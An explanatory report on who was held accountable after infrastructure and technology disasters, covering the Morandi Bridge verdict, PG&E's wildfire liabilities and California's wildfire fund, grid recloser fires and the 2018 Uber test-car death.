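About 200 metres of Genoa's Morandi Bridge fell during a rainstorm on August 14, 2018, killing 43 people. The road hung from steel cables encased in concrete, which made the steel hard to inspect, and the cables on one pylon had corroded. Autostrade per l'Italia, then privately controlled, ran the bridge under a state concession.

The trial of 57 people lasted four years. On July 16, 2026, the court convicted 32 of them, from Autostrade, its engineering subsidiary Spea and the transport ministry. Savonanews' *Ponte Morandi, tutti i dettagli della sentenza* (2026) put the combined sentences at more than 177 years, an average of about five and a half. Giovanni Castellucci, Autostrade's chief executive from 2005 to 2019, received the longest sentence, 12 years. Mauro Coletta, who had headed the ministry's oversight of motorway concessions, received five years, according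 to Il Foglio's *Ponte Morandi, nella sentenza di primo grado dodici anni a Castellucci* (2026).

The judges called the collapse "foreseeable and preventable" in a summary published with the verdict, according to AP's *The ex-CEO of Italian highway operator and 31 others convicted* (2026). ANSA reported testimony from an expert who served on the ministry's inquiry that the bridge's designer, Riccardo Morandi, had warned of corrosion in 1981 and that Autostrade had been told. From 1993, engineers repaired the cables on two of the pylons but not on the third, which later failed. Raffaele Caruso, a lawyer for victims, said no one had seriously asked whether the third pylon had the same defect. PG&E made a similar mistake with its worn hooks.

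Castellucci's defence made two claims that fit together badly. His lawyer said nobody had ever reported a safety risk, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ponte Morandi*. Castellucci himself said the bridge had worried him greatly, but that its upkeep was a matter for technical staff, whom he had given the people and money they needed, Blitz Quotidiano reported. He could have worried about the bridge without expecting it to fall, but his worry gave him a reason to ask about the third pylon's condition. Prosecutors went further and accused him of postponing necessary work, according to Holmberg (2026), in *Italy*, a report for the broadcaster DW.

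Matteo Repetti, an administrative lawyer, argues in *La giustizia del Ponte Morandi* (2026) that the verdict reflects a peculiarity of Italian law. Under the Italian criminal code, failing to prevent a harm that one has a legal duty to prevent counts as causing it. Courts hold that a company's top executive has such a duty, known as a "position of guarantee", and that delegating safety to qualified engineers does not fully end it, especially for decisions about maintenance budgets. Repetti says that in most democracies, criminal liability usually stops with operating managers unless the chief executive deliberately gave unlawful orders. He fears that Italy's approach will deter people from running large companies and make the country less safe.

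Repetti offers no evidence for that last prediction, and high pay may persuade people to accept the risk. He is more convincing about hindsight. He recalls that in 2013, opponents of a relief motorway dismissed the idea that the bridge would soon collapse as a fairy tale, and few people objected. But the campaigners' opinion is weak evidence of what Autostrade's engineers knew. And if delegation always protected the person who sets the budget, a company could underfund its maintenance department and leave that department responsible for the result.

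Autostrade and its subsidiary avoided trial by settling for about €30 million, after they had compensated victims and adopted new safety procedures. After the Camp Fire, by contrast, PG&E pleaded guilty to manslaughter and no individuals were charged.

The individual verdicts may still change on appeal. Castellucci's lawyers have said he will appeal, and Italian defendants can normally take a case through two further courts. Higher courts reversed the verdict on him in an earlier case, over a coach that fell from an Autostrade viaduct near Avellino in 2013, killing 40 people. Reuters' *Autostrade executives guilty of manslaughter in 2013 motorway accident* (2019) reported that a judge convicted six current and former managers in January 2019 but acquitted Castellucci. His conviction became final in April 2025, according to ANSA's *Parenti vittime Morandi, con condanna Castellucci sistema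 a nudo* (2025). He was already serving a six-year sentence in that case when the Genoa court sentenced him.

### What separated convictions from acquittals?

Control over money or safety rules seems to have mattered most. Blankenship set Massey's priorities and Castellucci ran Autostrade for 13 years before the bridge fell, whereas Harding had no say over the size of his crew. Michele Donferri Mitelli, Autostrade's head of maintenance and its number three, received 11 years, twice the sentence of its number two, Paolo Berti, according to Giornale di Brescia's *Ponte Morandi, l’ex ad di Autostrade Castellucci condannato a 12 anni*. The difference suggests that the judges gave more weight to responsibility for maintenance than to rank, though the court's full reasons may give another explanation.

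A written warning that reaches a named person also helps prosecutors a great deal. Blankenship could not plausibly say he was unaware of violations listed in the daily reports he received. After a conveyor belt killed Kim Yong-gyun, a 24-year-old worker at a South Korean power station, prosecutors charged the president of the company that owned the station. But judges acquitted the president because he was unlikely to have known about that belt's specific dangers, The Asia Business Daily reported, and the Supreme Court agreed.

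The recipient also has to understand the warning. Kaluza and Vidrine had the pressure readings, but misreading a test is different from ignoring its result. This is one reason a memo that spells out a danger is better evidence than a gauge reading.

A short gap between a decision and the harm is a poor predictor of conviction. The gap was only hours on the Deepwater Horizon and at Lac-Mégantic, and nobody was convicted over the deaths in either case. A short gap makes it easier to identify who acted last, so it may help prosecutors choose a defendant more than it helps them win. At Genoa, the neglect stretched over decades. The important factor there was that some defendants had held their posts for years and were still in them, or had only recently left, when the bridge fell.

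Statutes that assign specific duties to specific people made convictions easier, but usually for minor offences. Prosecutors could convict Blankenship under mine-safety law, and the Lac-Mégantic managers under railway law, without proving that they caused the disasters. Relying on such a statute is risky because it may not cover the people prosecutors want to charge. In the Deepwater Horizon case, the shipping law didn't cover the drilling supervisors because Congress had written it with crews in mind.

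South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, which took effect in January 2022, puts a legal duty directly on those who run a business. A quarry collapse two days later gave prosecutors their first case under the act. In 2026 a trial court acquitted the chairman of the quarry's owner, Sampyo, holding that the chief executive was the person responsible, The Asia Business Daily reported. A union federation called this a free pass for owners. If a company's owner makes decisions through a chief executive, lawmakers have to state clearly which of them carries the duty.

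### Are junior staff charged while senior staff escape?

The claim fits Lac-Mégantic best, where the three people tried over the deaths were a driver, a controller and a middle manager. The Deepwater Horizon case also gives it some support. The only people charged over the deaths worked on the rig, although prosecutors charged a BP vice-president, David Rainey, with lying about the size of the spill, and a jury acquitted him.

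At Upper Big Branch and Genoa, by contrast, prosecutors charged the chief executive. The chief executive in the Genoa case received the heaviest sentence. Blankenship, his counterpart at Upper Big Branch, did not, because the superintendent's offence carried a longer maximum than his own. Even in Portugal, where a victims' association complained that people with more responsibility should have been on trial, the indictment described the two power-company defendants as senior staff.

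The claim is also misleading about convictions. The workers at Lac-Mégantic and Goseong were acquitted, and the rig supervisors were not convicted of manslaughter. Junior staff may be easier to identify and charge, but jurors and judges can see that they had little power over their working conditions. Prosecution still harms people who are acquitted, as when Harding faced 47 charges for almost four years.

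In South Korea, criminal punishment may fall more heavily on those hired to do the work than on the companies that hire them. After a building under demolition in Gwangju collapsed in 2021, killing or injuring 17 people, officials of the main contractor received suspended sentences while subcontractors went to prison, according to Financial News' *Supreme Court, Suspended Sentence for Main Contractor in 'Gwangju Hakdong Disaster'* (2025). In a 2026 case about a worker's death at a power station site, the Supreme Court held that the power company was not liable as the client but left the contractor's conviction in place, The Asia Business Daily reported. A utility that hires others to trim its trees or inspect its poles may therefore shift some of the criminal risk to them.

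These six cases don't show how often executives are convicted. Each is well known partly because prosecutors charged somebody, so the list leaves out disasters like the Camp Fire. The cases also come from five countries with different rules on negligence, juries and corporate crime. Italy's readiness to convict executives may explain the Genoa verdict better than anything specific to the bridge collapse.

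The causes are also hard to separate because Blankenship had written warnings, controlled the mine and was subject to a statute aimed at his industry. His conviction doesn't show which of these the prosecution needed. The Genoa homicide convictions could also still be overturned on appeal, and then no individual in any of the six cases would stand convicted of causing a death.

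## Who paid for the fires, and did it make the grid safer?

Victims, insurers, shareholders and electricity customers have shared the cost of California's utility fires. People harmed by PG&E's fires of 2015 to 2018 received 71.25% of the value of their approved claims, with the last payment in October 2026. PG&E's lines now start fewer fires in the most dangerous areas. But stricter regulation, new switch settings and some wetter winters came soon after the huge legal bills, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the threat of having to pay.

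### A settlement paid partly in shares

PG&E filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in January 2019, less than three months after the Camp Fire. Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets a business keep operating while it negotiates with the people it owes. PG&E settled the fire claims for about $25.5 billion. Insurers got $11 billion and public bodies $1 billion, all in cash. The victims' share was $13.5 billion, but PG&E paid half of that in its own stock, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

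The money went into the Fire Victim Trust, which opened in July 2020 with $5.4 billion in cash and the shares, according to the trust's *About The Trust*. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, had wanted part of the money but dropped its claim before PG&E left bankruptcy, according to RTO Insider's *PG&E Resolves Dispute with Fire Victims, FEMA*.

Taking shares made the victims financially dependent on the company that had burned their homes. The trust held about 477 million shares, which had to be worth about $14 each for the settlement to reach its promised value. According to a press report reprinted by United Policyholders, they traded at around $10 in mid-2021, leaving the trust almost $2 billion short. If PG&E had started another fire as bad as the Camp Fire, the shares would probably have collapsed, costing the earlier victims money again. The trustee could sell early at a low price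 or make victims wait for their money. By the end of June 2021, the trust had paid out only $436 million, about 3% of the settlement.

The shares then recovered. When the trust sold its last block in December 2023, its assets came to just over $14 billion, more than the amount promised in the settlement. Victims still weren't paid in full because their losses were much larger than the settlement. Fire Victim Trust (2026) reports awards of $19.57 billion and payments of $13.96 billion.

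The trust first paid 30% of each approved claim and raised this to 45% in February 2022 (Fire Victim Trust, *Increased Pro Rata Payment Percentage*). The share had reached 70% by October 2024 (Fire Victim Trust, 2024). A final 1.25% followed a settlement with Davey Tree, a contractor the trust had pursued. A family with an approved claim of $500,000 received $356,250 in total. The last $6,250 arrived almost eight years after the Camp Fire, and inflation had reduced its value by then.

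Insurers recovered a smaller share, about 55 cents on the dollar of roughly $20 billion in claims, but they received cash, and their business is to bear such losses. PG&E's shareholders kept the company but lost most of their investment. The shares had traded at around $70 before the October 2017 fires.

### Why a criminal court could not order more

A criminal court can order an offender to compensate the victims, which is called restitution. Butte County's prosecutors looked into this and concluded that PG&E's bankruptcy would reduce or cancel any restitution order. The victims therefore could not rely on the company's guilty plea to 84 counts of manslaughter to recover the missing 29%.

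A Chapter 11 plan covers debts that arose before the court confirmed it. For this purpose, a debt arises when the debtor does the harmful act, even if no court has yet ordered payment. The Camp Fire came before the plan, and the U.S. Supreme Court has held that criminal restitution counts as a debt. Bankruptcy law makes an exception for criminal fines and restitution, but only when the debtor is an individual. In *Kelly v. Robinson* (1986), for example, a woman convicted of welfare fraud still had to pay restitution after she went bankrupt. The exceptions for companies cover certain debts from fraud, but none covers restitution. Prosecutors found one earlier decision on the question, from 1988, and it reached the same conclusion.

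The prosecutors asked the judge to keep the power to order restitution and to review the matter in six months, but they expected the bankruptcy court to make the final decision.

This rule can be defended because a bankrupt company has limited money, and restitution to one group of victims leaves less for the others. If the Camp Fire victims had kept a separate claim, they could have been paid ahead of people who lost homes in the 2017 fires, for which nobody was charged. The drawback is that a company can commit a crime, reorganise and stay in business without ever paying its victims in full, while a person convicted of the same crime would still owe the money.

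### When a company cannot pay for the harm

A limit on what a company can be made to pay also affects how careful it is. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, made this argument in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it could owe. Because it will never pay the excess, it has too little reason to prevent the harm.

Suppose a utility's lines have a 2% chance each year of starting a fire that does $30 billion of harm. Better inspections would cost $200 million a year and cut the chance to 1%. The expected harm would fall from $600 million a year to $300 million, so society would gain $300 million by spending $200 million. But if the utility has only $10 billion to lose, its own expected payments would fall from $200 million a year to $100 million. A utility that cared only about profit would not spend $200 million to save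 $100 million. It would need at least $20 billion at stake for the inspections to pay for themselves.

This calculation assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a utility that did the inspections would owe nothing even if a fire started, so the inspections would save it the whole $200 million in expected payments and it would just break even. Shavell showed that negligence rules can give firms with limited assets a stronger incentive to be careful than strict liability does, provided courts can tell who was careful.

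PG&E was a less extreme case than the firm in this example, since it raised $25.5 billion by borrowing and issuing shares. Managers may also fear losing their jobs in a bankruptcy, even if they lose little of their own money. But the example shows why increasing damages does not help once a company has nothing left to pay them with. A regulator can avoid the problem by ordering the inspections and letting the utility charge customers for them.

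### California's wildfire fund

In July 2019, while PG&E was in bankruptcy, California created the wildfire fund through the law AB 1054. The fund works somewhat like an insurance policy that the three large private utilities share. Its planned capacity was about $21 billion, split between shareholders and customers. By June 2026 the utilities' shareholders had paid in $9.6 billion, according to the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), which oversees the fund. A surcharge that runs until 2036 raises about $900 million a year from 11.5 million customers, or roughly $78 each.

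When a utility's equipment causes a fire, the utility settles the claims and pays the first $1 billion in a year, often with help from its insurers. The fund reimburses the rest if the settlements were reasonable. For example, PG&E expects the Dixie Fire to cost it $2.15 billion, so it can recover $1.15 billion. The Kincade Fire cost about $1.325 billion, but PG&E was in bankruptcy when the fire started, so the fund covers only 40% of the amount above $1 billion, or $130 million.

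The CPUC then decides whether the utility acted prudently. If the utility did not, it must repay the fund with shareholders' money. PG&E applied for this review of the Kincade and Dixie fires in November 2025, and a proposed decision was due a year later, with a possible extension of six months. PG&E could owe nothing or the full amount the fund had paid it.

AB 1054 makes this review easier for a utility that holds a safety certificate. Normally a utility has to prove that it acted prudently. If it has a certificate, the CPUC presumes that it did unless someone raises serious doubt, which the utility must then answer. To get the certificate, a utility needs an approved wildfire plan, a safety committee on its board and executive pay tied to safety. These conditions concern how the company is organised more than the state of any particular tower. Edison held a certificate when the Eaton Fire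 started beneath its idle line.

The certificate also caps what shareholders must repay over any three-year period at 20% of the equity the utility has invested in its power lines. If that equity is $20 billion and an imprudent utility causes a $15 billion fire, the utility pays the first $1 billion and repays the fund $4 billion. The fund covers the other $10 billion, much of it with customers' money. The cap does not apply if the utility had no valid certificate or showed conscious or willful disregard for other people's safety.

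The limit makes bankruptcy less likely, so victims are more likely to be paid in full and the utility can borrow more cheaply. But it also recreates part of the judgment-proof problem by law. The imprudent utility in this example loses $5 billion over a $15 billion fire, so cutting the yearly risk by one percentage point is worth $50 million to it and $150 million to society. The prudence review offsets some of this, because a careful utility repays nothing. How much it offsets depends on whether the CPUC is willing to find a certified utility imprudent.

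### The Eaton Fire could empty the fund

In its first five years, the fund handled only two fires, both PG&E's. By June 2026 it had paid out $1.13 billion. Losses from the Eaton Fire are far larger. Estimates of the insured losses alone range from about $7 billion to almost $23 billion. The fund held $14.4 billion in March 2026, and its administrators have warned that the Eaton claims could use up all of it.

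Edison could gain access to this money without admitting that it caused the fire. A fire also qualifies if someone blames a utility for it, the utility settles the claim and a court approves the dismissal. Edison reported one such settlement in September 2025. This rule lets the utility start paying victims before investigators finish, but customers' money can then cover a fire whose cause nobody has formally established.

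That same month, California passed SB 254, which closed the original fund to new fires and created a second account of up to $18 billion for fires that started after September 19, 2025. Customers would contribute $9 billion by paying the surcharge for another ten years. Shareholders would pay $5.1 billion in yearly instalments from 2029, and another $3.9 billion if the account were likely to run out. By mid-2026 the account was still empty, and it will expire unless the administrators activate it by the end of 2028. A study required by SB 254 estimated that a fund would need $36 billion to have a 75% chance of lasting 20 years.

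### The failed reform of 2026

In August 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom tried to reduce the utilities' liability. His plan would have cut what the utilities owed some victims and stopped insurers from suing them to recover payouts to homeowners, according to Associated Press' *California Legislature to vote on wildfire reforms* (2026). Newsom argued that the plan would steady the state's high electricity rates.

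The ban on insurers' lawsuits would have shifted much of the cost of fires from electricity bills to insurance bills. Dixon (2026) calculated in *Utilities Paid Approximately $38 Billion in Compensation Between 2017 and 2024* that 40% of what California's utilities paid out in those years, or about $15 billion, went to insurers and 56% went to injured parties. Insurers said they would have to raise premiums if they could no longer recover such sums. The ban would also have weakened the utilities' incentive to prevent fires, because insured damage would have cost them much less.

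Survivors protested outside the governor's mansion. Joy Chen, who runs the Every Fire Survivor's Network, wrote that companies that repeatedly cause disasters "must be held accountable, not protected and enriched", according to Firehouse's *Utilities Threaten Action if CA Legislators Fail to Limit Liabilities for Wildfires* (2026).

Newsom could not find the votes and accepted a much narrower bill, SB 492. It would have sped up payments to victims and stopped hedge funds from buying fire claims. S&P Global (2026) reported that it would also have capped the fees of insurers' lawyers at 10% of a settlement and denied bonuses to senior executives whose utility started a fire that damaged or destroyed 500 or more buildings. The bonus rule was aimed at a gap in who had paid for PG&E's fires, since shareholders bore the cost while an insurer paid the settlement with the company's former leaders.

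The Assembly dropped this bill too, without a vote, on September 1. Fortune (2026) reported that its speaker, Robert Rivas, said the bill did not yet deliver "meaningful reform" and promised to revisit the subject in the fall. KTVU's *Wildfire victim compromise bill collapses in California Assembly* reported that PG&E's shares rose 7% within minutes. Investors apparently preferred no law to this bill, perhaps because they still hoped for a better deal.

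Edison has since pressed for a special session of the legislature. Its chief executive, Pedro Pizarro, said uncertainty about liability was adding hundreds of millions of dollars to borrowing costs, which customers would pay. Pizarro has an obvious interest in lower liability, but Claims Journal's *Edison Pushing for Wildfire Liability Deal Before Lawmakers Depart* (2026) reported that the credit-rating firm Fitch had just changed its outlook for Edison from stable to negative. According to Walters's *Despite lame duck status, Newsom could take a final shot* (2026), there was still only speculation in late October that Newsom might call a session or seek a deal in December, before his term ends in January 2027.

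### Edison's faster payments

Two researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, studied Edison's programme of direct payments to Eaton Fire victims who agree not to sue, and summarised the results in *Why quick compensation hasn't replaced Eaton fire lawsuits* (Dixon, 2026). Edison supplied the data but did not pay them for the analysis.

| | Edison's programme | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An offer 36 days on average after a claim was substantially complete | After the Thomas and Woolsey fires, over two years to agree on how to mediate, then more years to work through claims |
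| Lawyers | None in about 60% of claims | Usually needed |
| Take-up by October 2026 | Claims for 25% of the nearly 6,000 properties with a destroyed building | Tens of thousands of parties |

By October 1, Edison had received 5,000 claims and made 2,900 offers. People accepted about 80% of the offers. The average claim for a destroyed home was $1.95 million, of which Edison paid just over $850,000 after deducting insurance.

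The speed is impressive, but the 36 days don't include the time spent completing a claim or waiting for the money. By late April 2026, six months after the launch, Edison had offered $475 million and paid $95 million. People with simple losses may also be more likely to apply, so the programme might be slower if everyone used it.

Most survivors have chosen to wait for the courts. Some told the RAND researchers that the offers were too low to cover rebuilding, the loss of the use of their homes, or distress. Carollo reported that others objected to giving up their lawsuits. An early offer can be reasonable even if it is lower than a jury award, because the family gets the money sooner and may avoid paying a lawyer. Suppose a family could win $1 million in five years and pay its lawyer a third. It would keep about $667,000, so $600,000 now might well be better. But the programme was open only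 until November 30, 2026, two months before the first Eaton trial, so families had to decide before they knew how strong their case was.

### Five years of probation

PG&E was on probation for the San Bruno crimes from January 2017 to January 2022, and started several of its worst fires in that time. The original sentence had little to do with power lines. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Judge Thelton Henderson ordered a compliance programme to prevent gas pipeline crimes, with a monitor to approve it and inspect the company's records. Butte County prosecutors later concluded that the convictions had changed nothing on the electrical side of the company.

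Judge William Alsup, who took over the case, extended the probation to wildfires in April 2019. He ordered PG&E to obey the state's tree-clearance laws and carry out its own wildfire plan, and barred it from paying dividends until it did. The monitor's staff began checking the tree work and found that crews had missed many dangerous trees. They also found that PG&E was not concentrating on its most dangerous lines. The CPUC reached the same conclusion in 2021. Less than 5% of the company's enhanced tree work in 2020 was on the 20 lines that PG&E itself ranked as riskiest.

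Alsup wrote in his final report, in January 2022, that PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires during its probation. The fires killed 113 people and burned almost 24,000 buildings. He said the court had failed to rehabilitate the company and called PG&E a "continuing menace to California".

This record is damning, but it doesn't show that Alsup's own conditions were useless. Almost all of those deaths came from the fires of 2017 and 2018, before he extended the probation to power lines. PG&E also could not have replaced equipment it had neglected for decades in under three years. The missed trees and badly chosen lines are better evidence against the company, because it could have corrected both quickly.

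Alsup had limited means of punishing PG&E. Stopping the dividend had little effect because PG&E had already suspended it. He was more effective at uncovering information. He forced PG&E to explain in public what it had done before the Dixie Fire, and the monitor gave the CPUC evidence it could act on.

### Did PG&E's lines start fewer fires?

PG&E did far more safety work after its bankruptcy filing. PG&E (2026) told the CPUC that it inspected almost 50,000 transmission structures in 2019 and strengthened 723 miles of line between 2019 and 2021. It also worked on 1.5 to 1.8 million trees a year. These figures measure how much work PG&E did, and the monitor found that work in the wrong places prevents few fires. The strengthened lines were only about 3% of the roughly 25,000 miles of local line that PG&E runs through areas of high fire danger.

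Public safety power shutoffs work more directly, because a line without power almost never starts a fire. In late October 2019, PG&E turned off the power to more than 900,000 homes and businesses. Its crews later found trees and branches lying on the dead lines, some of which would probably have started fires if the power had been on. The shutoff caused enormous disruption, including for people who depended on electric medical equipment. PG&E also left the power on in the line that started the Kincade Fire.

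Fast-trip settings are a less drastic measure. When a fault occurs, the switch cuts the power within about a tenth of a second and leaves it off until a crew has checked the line, whereas a recloser normally restores it. PG&E began using these settings on many lines in late July 2021, two weeks after the Dixie Fire started, and extended them to all its local lines in high-risk areas in 2022. It reported that these lines started about 68% fewer fires that year than the average for 2018 to 2020, after adjusting for the weather.

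That is PG&E's own estimate, but independent work supports its main conclusion. In *Risk-Cost Tradeoffs in Power Sector Wildfire Prevention* (2024), the economists Warner, Callaway and Fowlie compared PG&E's methods and found that fast-trip settings prevented fires much more cheaply than clearing trees or burying lines. PG&E ended its enhanced tree programme after 2022 because it considered the settings more effective. However, they cause many more sudden outages, since a squirrel or branch touching a line can now cut power to a valley for hours. They also apply mainly to local lines, while the Camp, Kincade and Eaton fires all started on transmission towers.

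The damage has fallen as well. PG&E started fires that cost more than $1 billion in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021, but on current estimates it started none that costly from 2022 to 2025. The cost of the 2022 Mosquito Fire, now estimated at $400 million, would have to more than double to reach $1 billion. By the end of 2025, PG&E had paid $3.3 billion for the Kincade, Dixie and Mosquito fires together, compared with the $25.5 billion settlement for the earlier ones.

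Location explains part of that difference. The Dixie Fire burned 960,000 acres, more than six times the area of the Camp Fire, but it burned mostly through forest and destroyed 1,311 buildings, compared with almost 19,000 in the Camp Fire. The weather also helped. Wildfires from all causes burned about 4.3 million acres in California in 2020 and 2.6 million in 2021, but less than 400,000 in each of the next two years. Some of the fall in damage would have happened anyway. The fall in the number of fires that PG&E's lines started is better evidence of a safer grid, because that number depends less on where fires start and how far the wind carries them.

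### Liability, regulation or both?

California's courts had been making private utilities pay for fires without proof of fault since at least 1999, but that rule alone did not stop PG&E from letting its hooks wear out. PG&E's behaviour changed after its losses threatened to destroy it, which suggests that liability can work once it is large enough for a company to notice.

But regulation tightened in the same two years. State law began to require detailed yearly plans for preventing fires, including rules for shutoffs and for disabling reclosers, as Plural Policy's *SB 292* (2025) describes. PG&E also had a largely new board, and the judge in its criminal case was monitoring its power lines. No comparable utility went through bankruptcy without the new rules, or faced the rules without fearing bankruptcy, so the data can't separate their effects. The spending on prevention doesn't prove deterrence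 either, because customers paid for most of it and shareholders can earn a return on strengthened lines.

The timing of the fast-trip settings counts against liability as the main explanation. If fear of damages had driven PG&E's decisions, it should have adopted the cheapest effective measure first. The settings were cheap, and Edison and San Diego's utility already used similar ones, but PG&E didn't adopt them until July 2021, two and a half years after its bankruptcy filing and two weeks into another enormous fire.

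The shutoffs are a better example of how liability changed PG&E's behavior. PG&E adopted them in 2018, soon after the North Bay fires, and had a strong financial reason to use them widely, because a fire could cost it billions of dollars while spoiled food and closed shops cost it very little. In *Gantner v. PG&E* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a customer could not sue the company over shutoffs that followed the CPUC's rules, even if poor maintenance had made them necessary. Liability for fires therefore gave PG&E a reason to prevent them, but also to choose a method whose cost fell on other people. To limit this, the CPUC requires utilities to use shutoffs only as a last resort.

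## Who was blamed when automated systems caused harm?

Five well-known failures of automated systems led to only two criminal convictions, both of people in the driver's seat of a car that was steering itself. The systems were switches on the power grid, an Uber test car, Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing's flight-control software, and an Australian program that sent out unlawful debt notices. The companies and governments behind them paid large sums, but no court convicted them or any designer or manager.

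*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can take the blame for an automated system despite having had only limited control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, and this can happen by accident or by design. A case fits the description only if the nearest person took the blame and had little control. It is usually easy to find out who took the blame, but much harder to judge how much control they had.

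### How grid switches helped start the Witch Fire

Reclosers restore power automatically after a fault because most faults clear by themselves. *Electricity-caused fire*, from the Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission's inquiry into the February 2009 fires in Australia, reports that 70 to 75% of faults over a year are brief, such as when a branch brushes a wire and falls away. A recloser then restores power within seconds, when customers might otherwise wait one to three hours for a crew. But if a wire has broken and is lying in dry grass, each attempt to restore power sends more current into the fault.

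At 8:53 a.m. on October 21, 2007, a 14-mile San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) power line had a fault. The area was under an extreme fire weather warning. Circuit breakers cut the power and restored it ten seconds later, and did the same after faults at 11:22 and 12:23. State fire investigators concluded that hot particles from the third fault lit the grass below. A pilot saw the fire six minutes later.

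The breakers would have stayed open if a second fault had come within two minutes of the first. These faults were at least an hour apart, so the equipment treated each one as new. Even after SDG&E knew about the fire, it could turn off automatic reclosing remotely at only one end of the line and had to send a worker to the other. At 3:25 p.m. the line faulted again, and the breaker at that other end restored power. An operator shut the line down two minutes later. The Witch Fire destroyed 1,141 homes and merged with another fire, and together they killed two people.

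SDG&E had reason to know the risk. A 2001 field guide on preventing power-line fires warned that reclosers "may cause repeated arcing and increase the probability of igniting vegetation", and an SDG&E vice-president essentially agreed under cross-examination. The equipment had also recorded roughly where each fault occurred. All four recorded locations were within about a tenth of a mile of each other, which suggested a persistent problem in one place, but nobody at SDG&E retrieved the readings until the next day.

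SDG&E defended its staff. In *Prepared Rebuttal Testimony of Ali Yari* (Yari, 2016), the company's director of grid operations explained that faults are not unusual on a windy day and that another fire was threatening one of the region's main transmission lines. The control room had sent workers to both ends of the line within 15 minutes of the first fault. One reported that the wind was blowing "a gazillion miles an hour" and that the line could not be checked without a helicopter.

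SDG&E also argued that turning off the reclosers after the second fault would not have prevented the fire. That is probably right, because the power was already back on and the third fault itself produced the sparks. But if SDG&E had turned them off that morning because of the weather, the first fault would have left the line dead until somebody inspected it.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Denying Application* (2017) accepted that SDG&E's use of reclosers was normal industry practice but still found the company imprudent. The line had suffered more than one fault on only nine days in 24 years, and the commission held that SDG&E should have acted sooner after repeated faults in such weather. It refused to let the company charge customers $379 million of the $2.4 billion it had spent on claims from this fire and two others. SDG&E had earlier paid a $14.75 million penalty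 without admitting a violation. The commission blamed the company's management and did not single out the control-room operator or field workers.

### A recloser for 20 customers

The Kilmore East fire killed 119 people in Australia on Black Saturday, February 7, 2009. It began when a wire about 43 years old broke on a rural line that served 20 customers and was owned by the power company SP AusNet. A recloser, a device that automatically restores power after a fault, turned the power back on three times. As a result, the broken wire gave off plasma at 5,000°C for a total of 3.6 seconds, instead of the 0.2 seconds it would have lasted if the power had stayed off after the first fault. Experts told the Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission that the fire probably would not have started without the recloser.

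Power companies in Victoria had been turning off some reclosers on dangerous days for at least 20 years. SP AusNet's policy did not cover this one, an old mechanical type that a worker had to disable on site. There were more than 1,000 of these in the state, so visiting them all before each dangerous day was impractical. The commission instead recommended disabling reclosing on such lines for the riskiest six weeks of every fire season.

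Paul Adams, a former SP AusNet manager, described the conflict between preventing fires and keeping the power on. "With a bushfire mitigation hat on it is an easy decision", he told the inquiry, but thinking of customers would lead to the opposite one. The companies also had financial incentives to keep the power on. Yet reclosers do less for customers on the worst days, because high winds bring down trees and wires. Only 32% of the faults on SP AusNet's three-phase network on Black Saturday were brief. PG&E also favoured reliability until it introduced its fast-trip settings in 2021.

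An employee of the contractor had inspected the line a year earlier and missed a badly fitted part near the end of the wire. The commission concentrated on his training, although he was the obvious individual to blame and had failed two audits. His course notes included an instruction to "quickly scan" each stretch of wire, which contradicted SP AusNet's own manual, and no inspection manual described the defect. The man who designed the course had limited experience of inspecting lines. The commission also criticised the state's safety regulator, which had assigned the equivalent of two of its 90 staff to bushfire prevention.

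The defendants settled with the victims for A$494.7 million after a 208-day trial, so no court decided whether SP AusNet had been negligent. *Matthews v AusNet Electricity Services Pty Ltd* (Eburn, 2014) reports that SP AusNet agreed to pay A$378.6 million, the inspection contractor A$12.5 million (less than 3% of the settlement), and the state of Victoria the rest.

The judge who approved the deal doubted that the victims would have won their argument about the recloser, because they would have had to show that the fire did not start in the first fraction of a second, before the power went off. He was assessing the risks of continuing the trial and did not have to decide what had happened. The commission's view is more persuasive on the physics, because 18 times as much arcing makes ignition much more likely. Still, the judge's doubt shows how hard it can be to prove that an automatic action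 caused a fire.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

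- About 6 seconds before the impact, Vasquez looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.
- At 5.6 seconds, the car's sensors detected Herzberg. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist at different times, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict her path correctly.
- At 1.2 seconds, the software determined that a collision was imminent. The car could no longer avoid it within the braking limits that Uber had set, so the design relied on Vasquez to act.
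- About 1 second before the impact, she looked up. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, even if braking would make it less severe. A car braking hard loses roughly 15 mph every second, so even late braking could have made the impact much slower. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber turned these off whenever its software was driving.

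Uber knew that the software was unfinished and that safety depended on the operator. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its self-driving unit had no standalone safety division. People who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, a problem called automation complacency. Uber's cameras could show whether operators were watching the road, but the company rarely reviewed the recordings.

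The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In March 2019, the Yavapai County attorney, who had taken the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The office did not publicly explain its reasoning in detail. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*).

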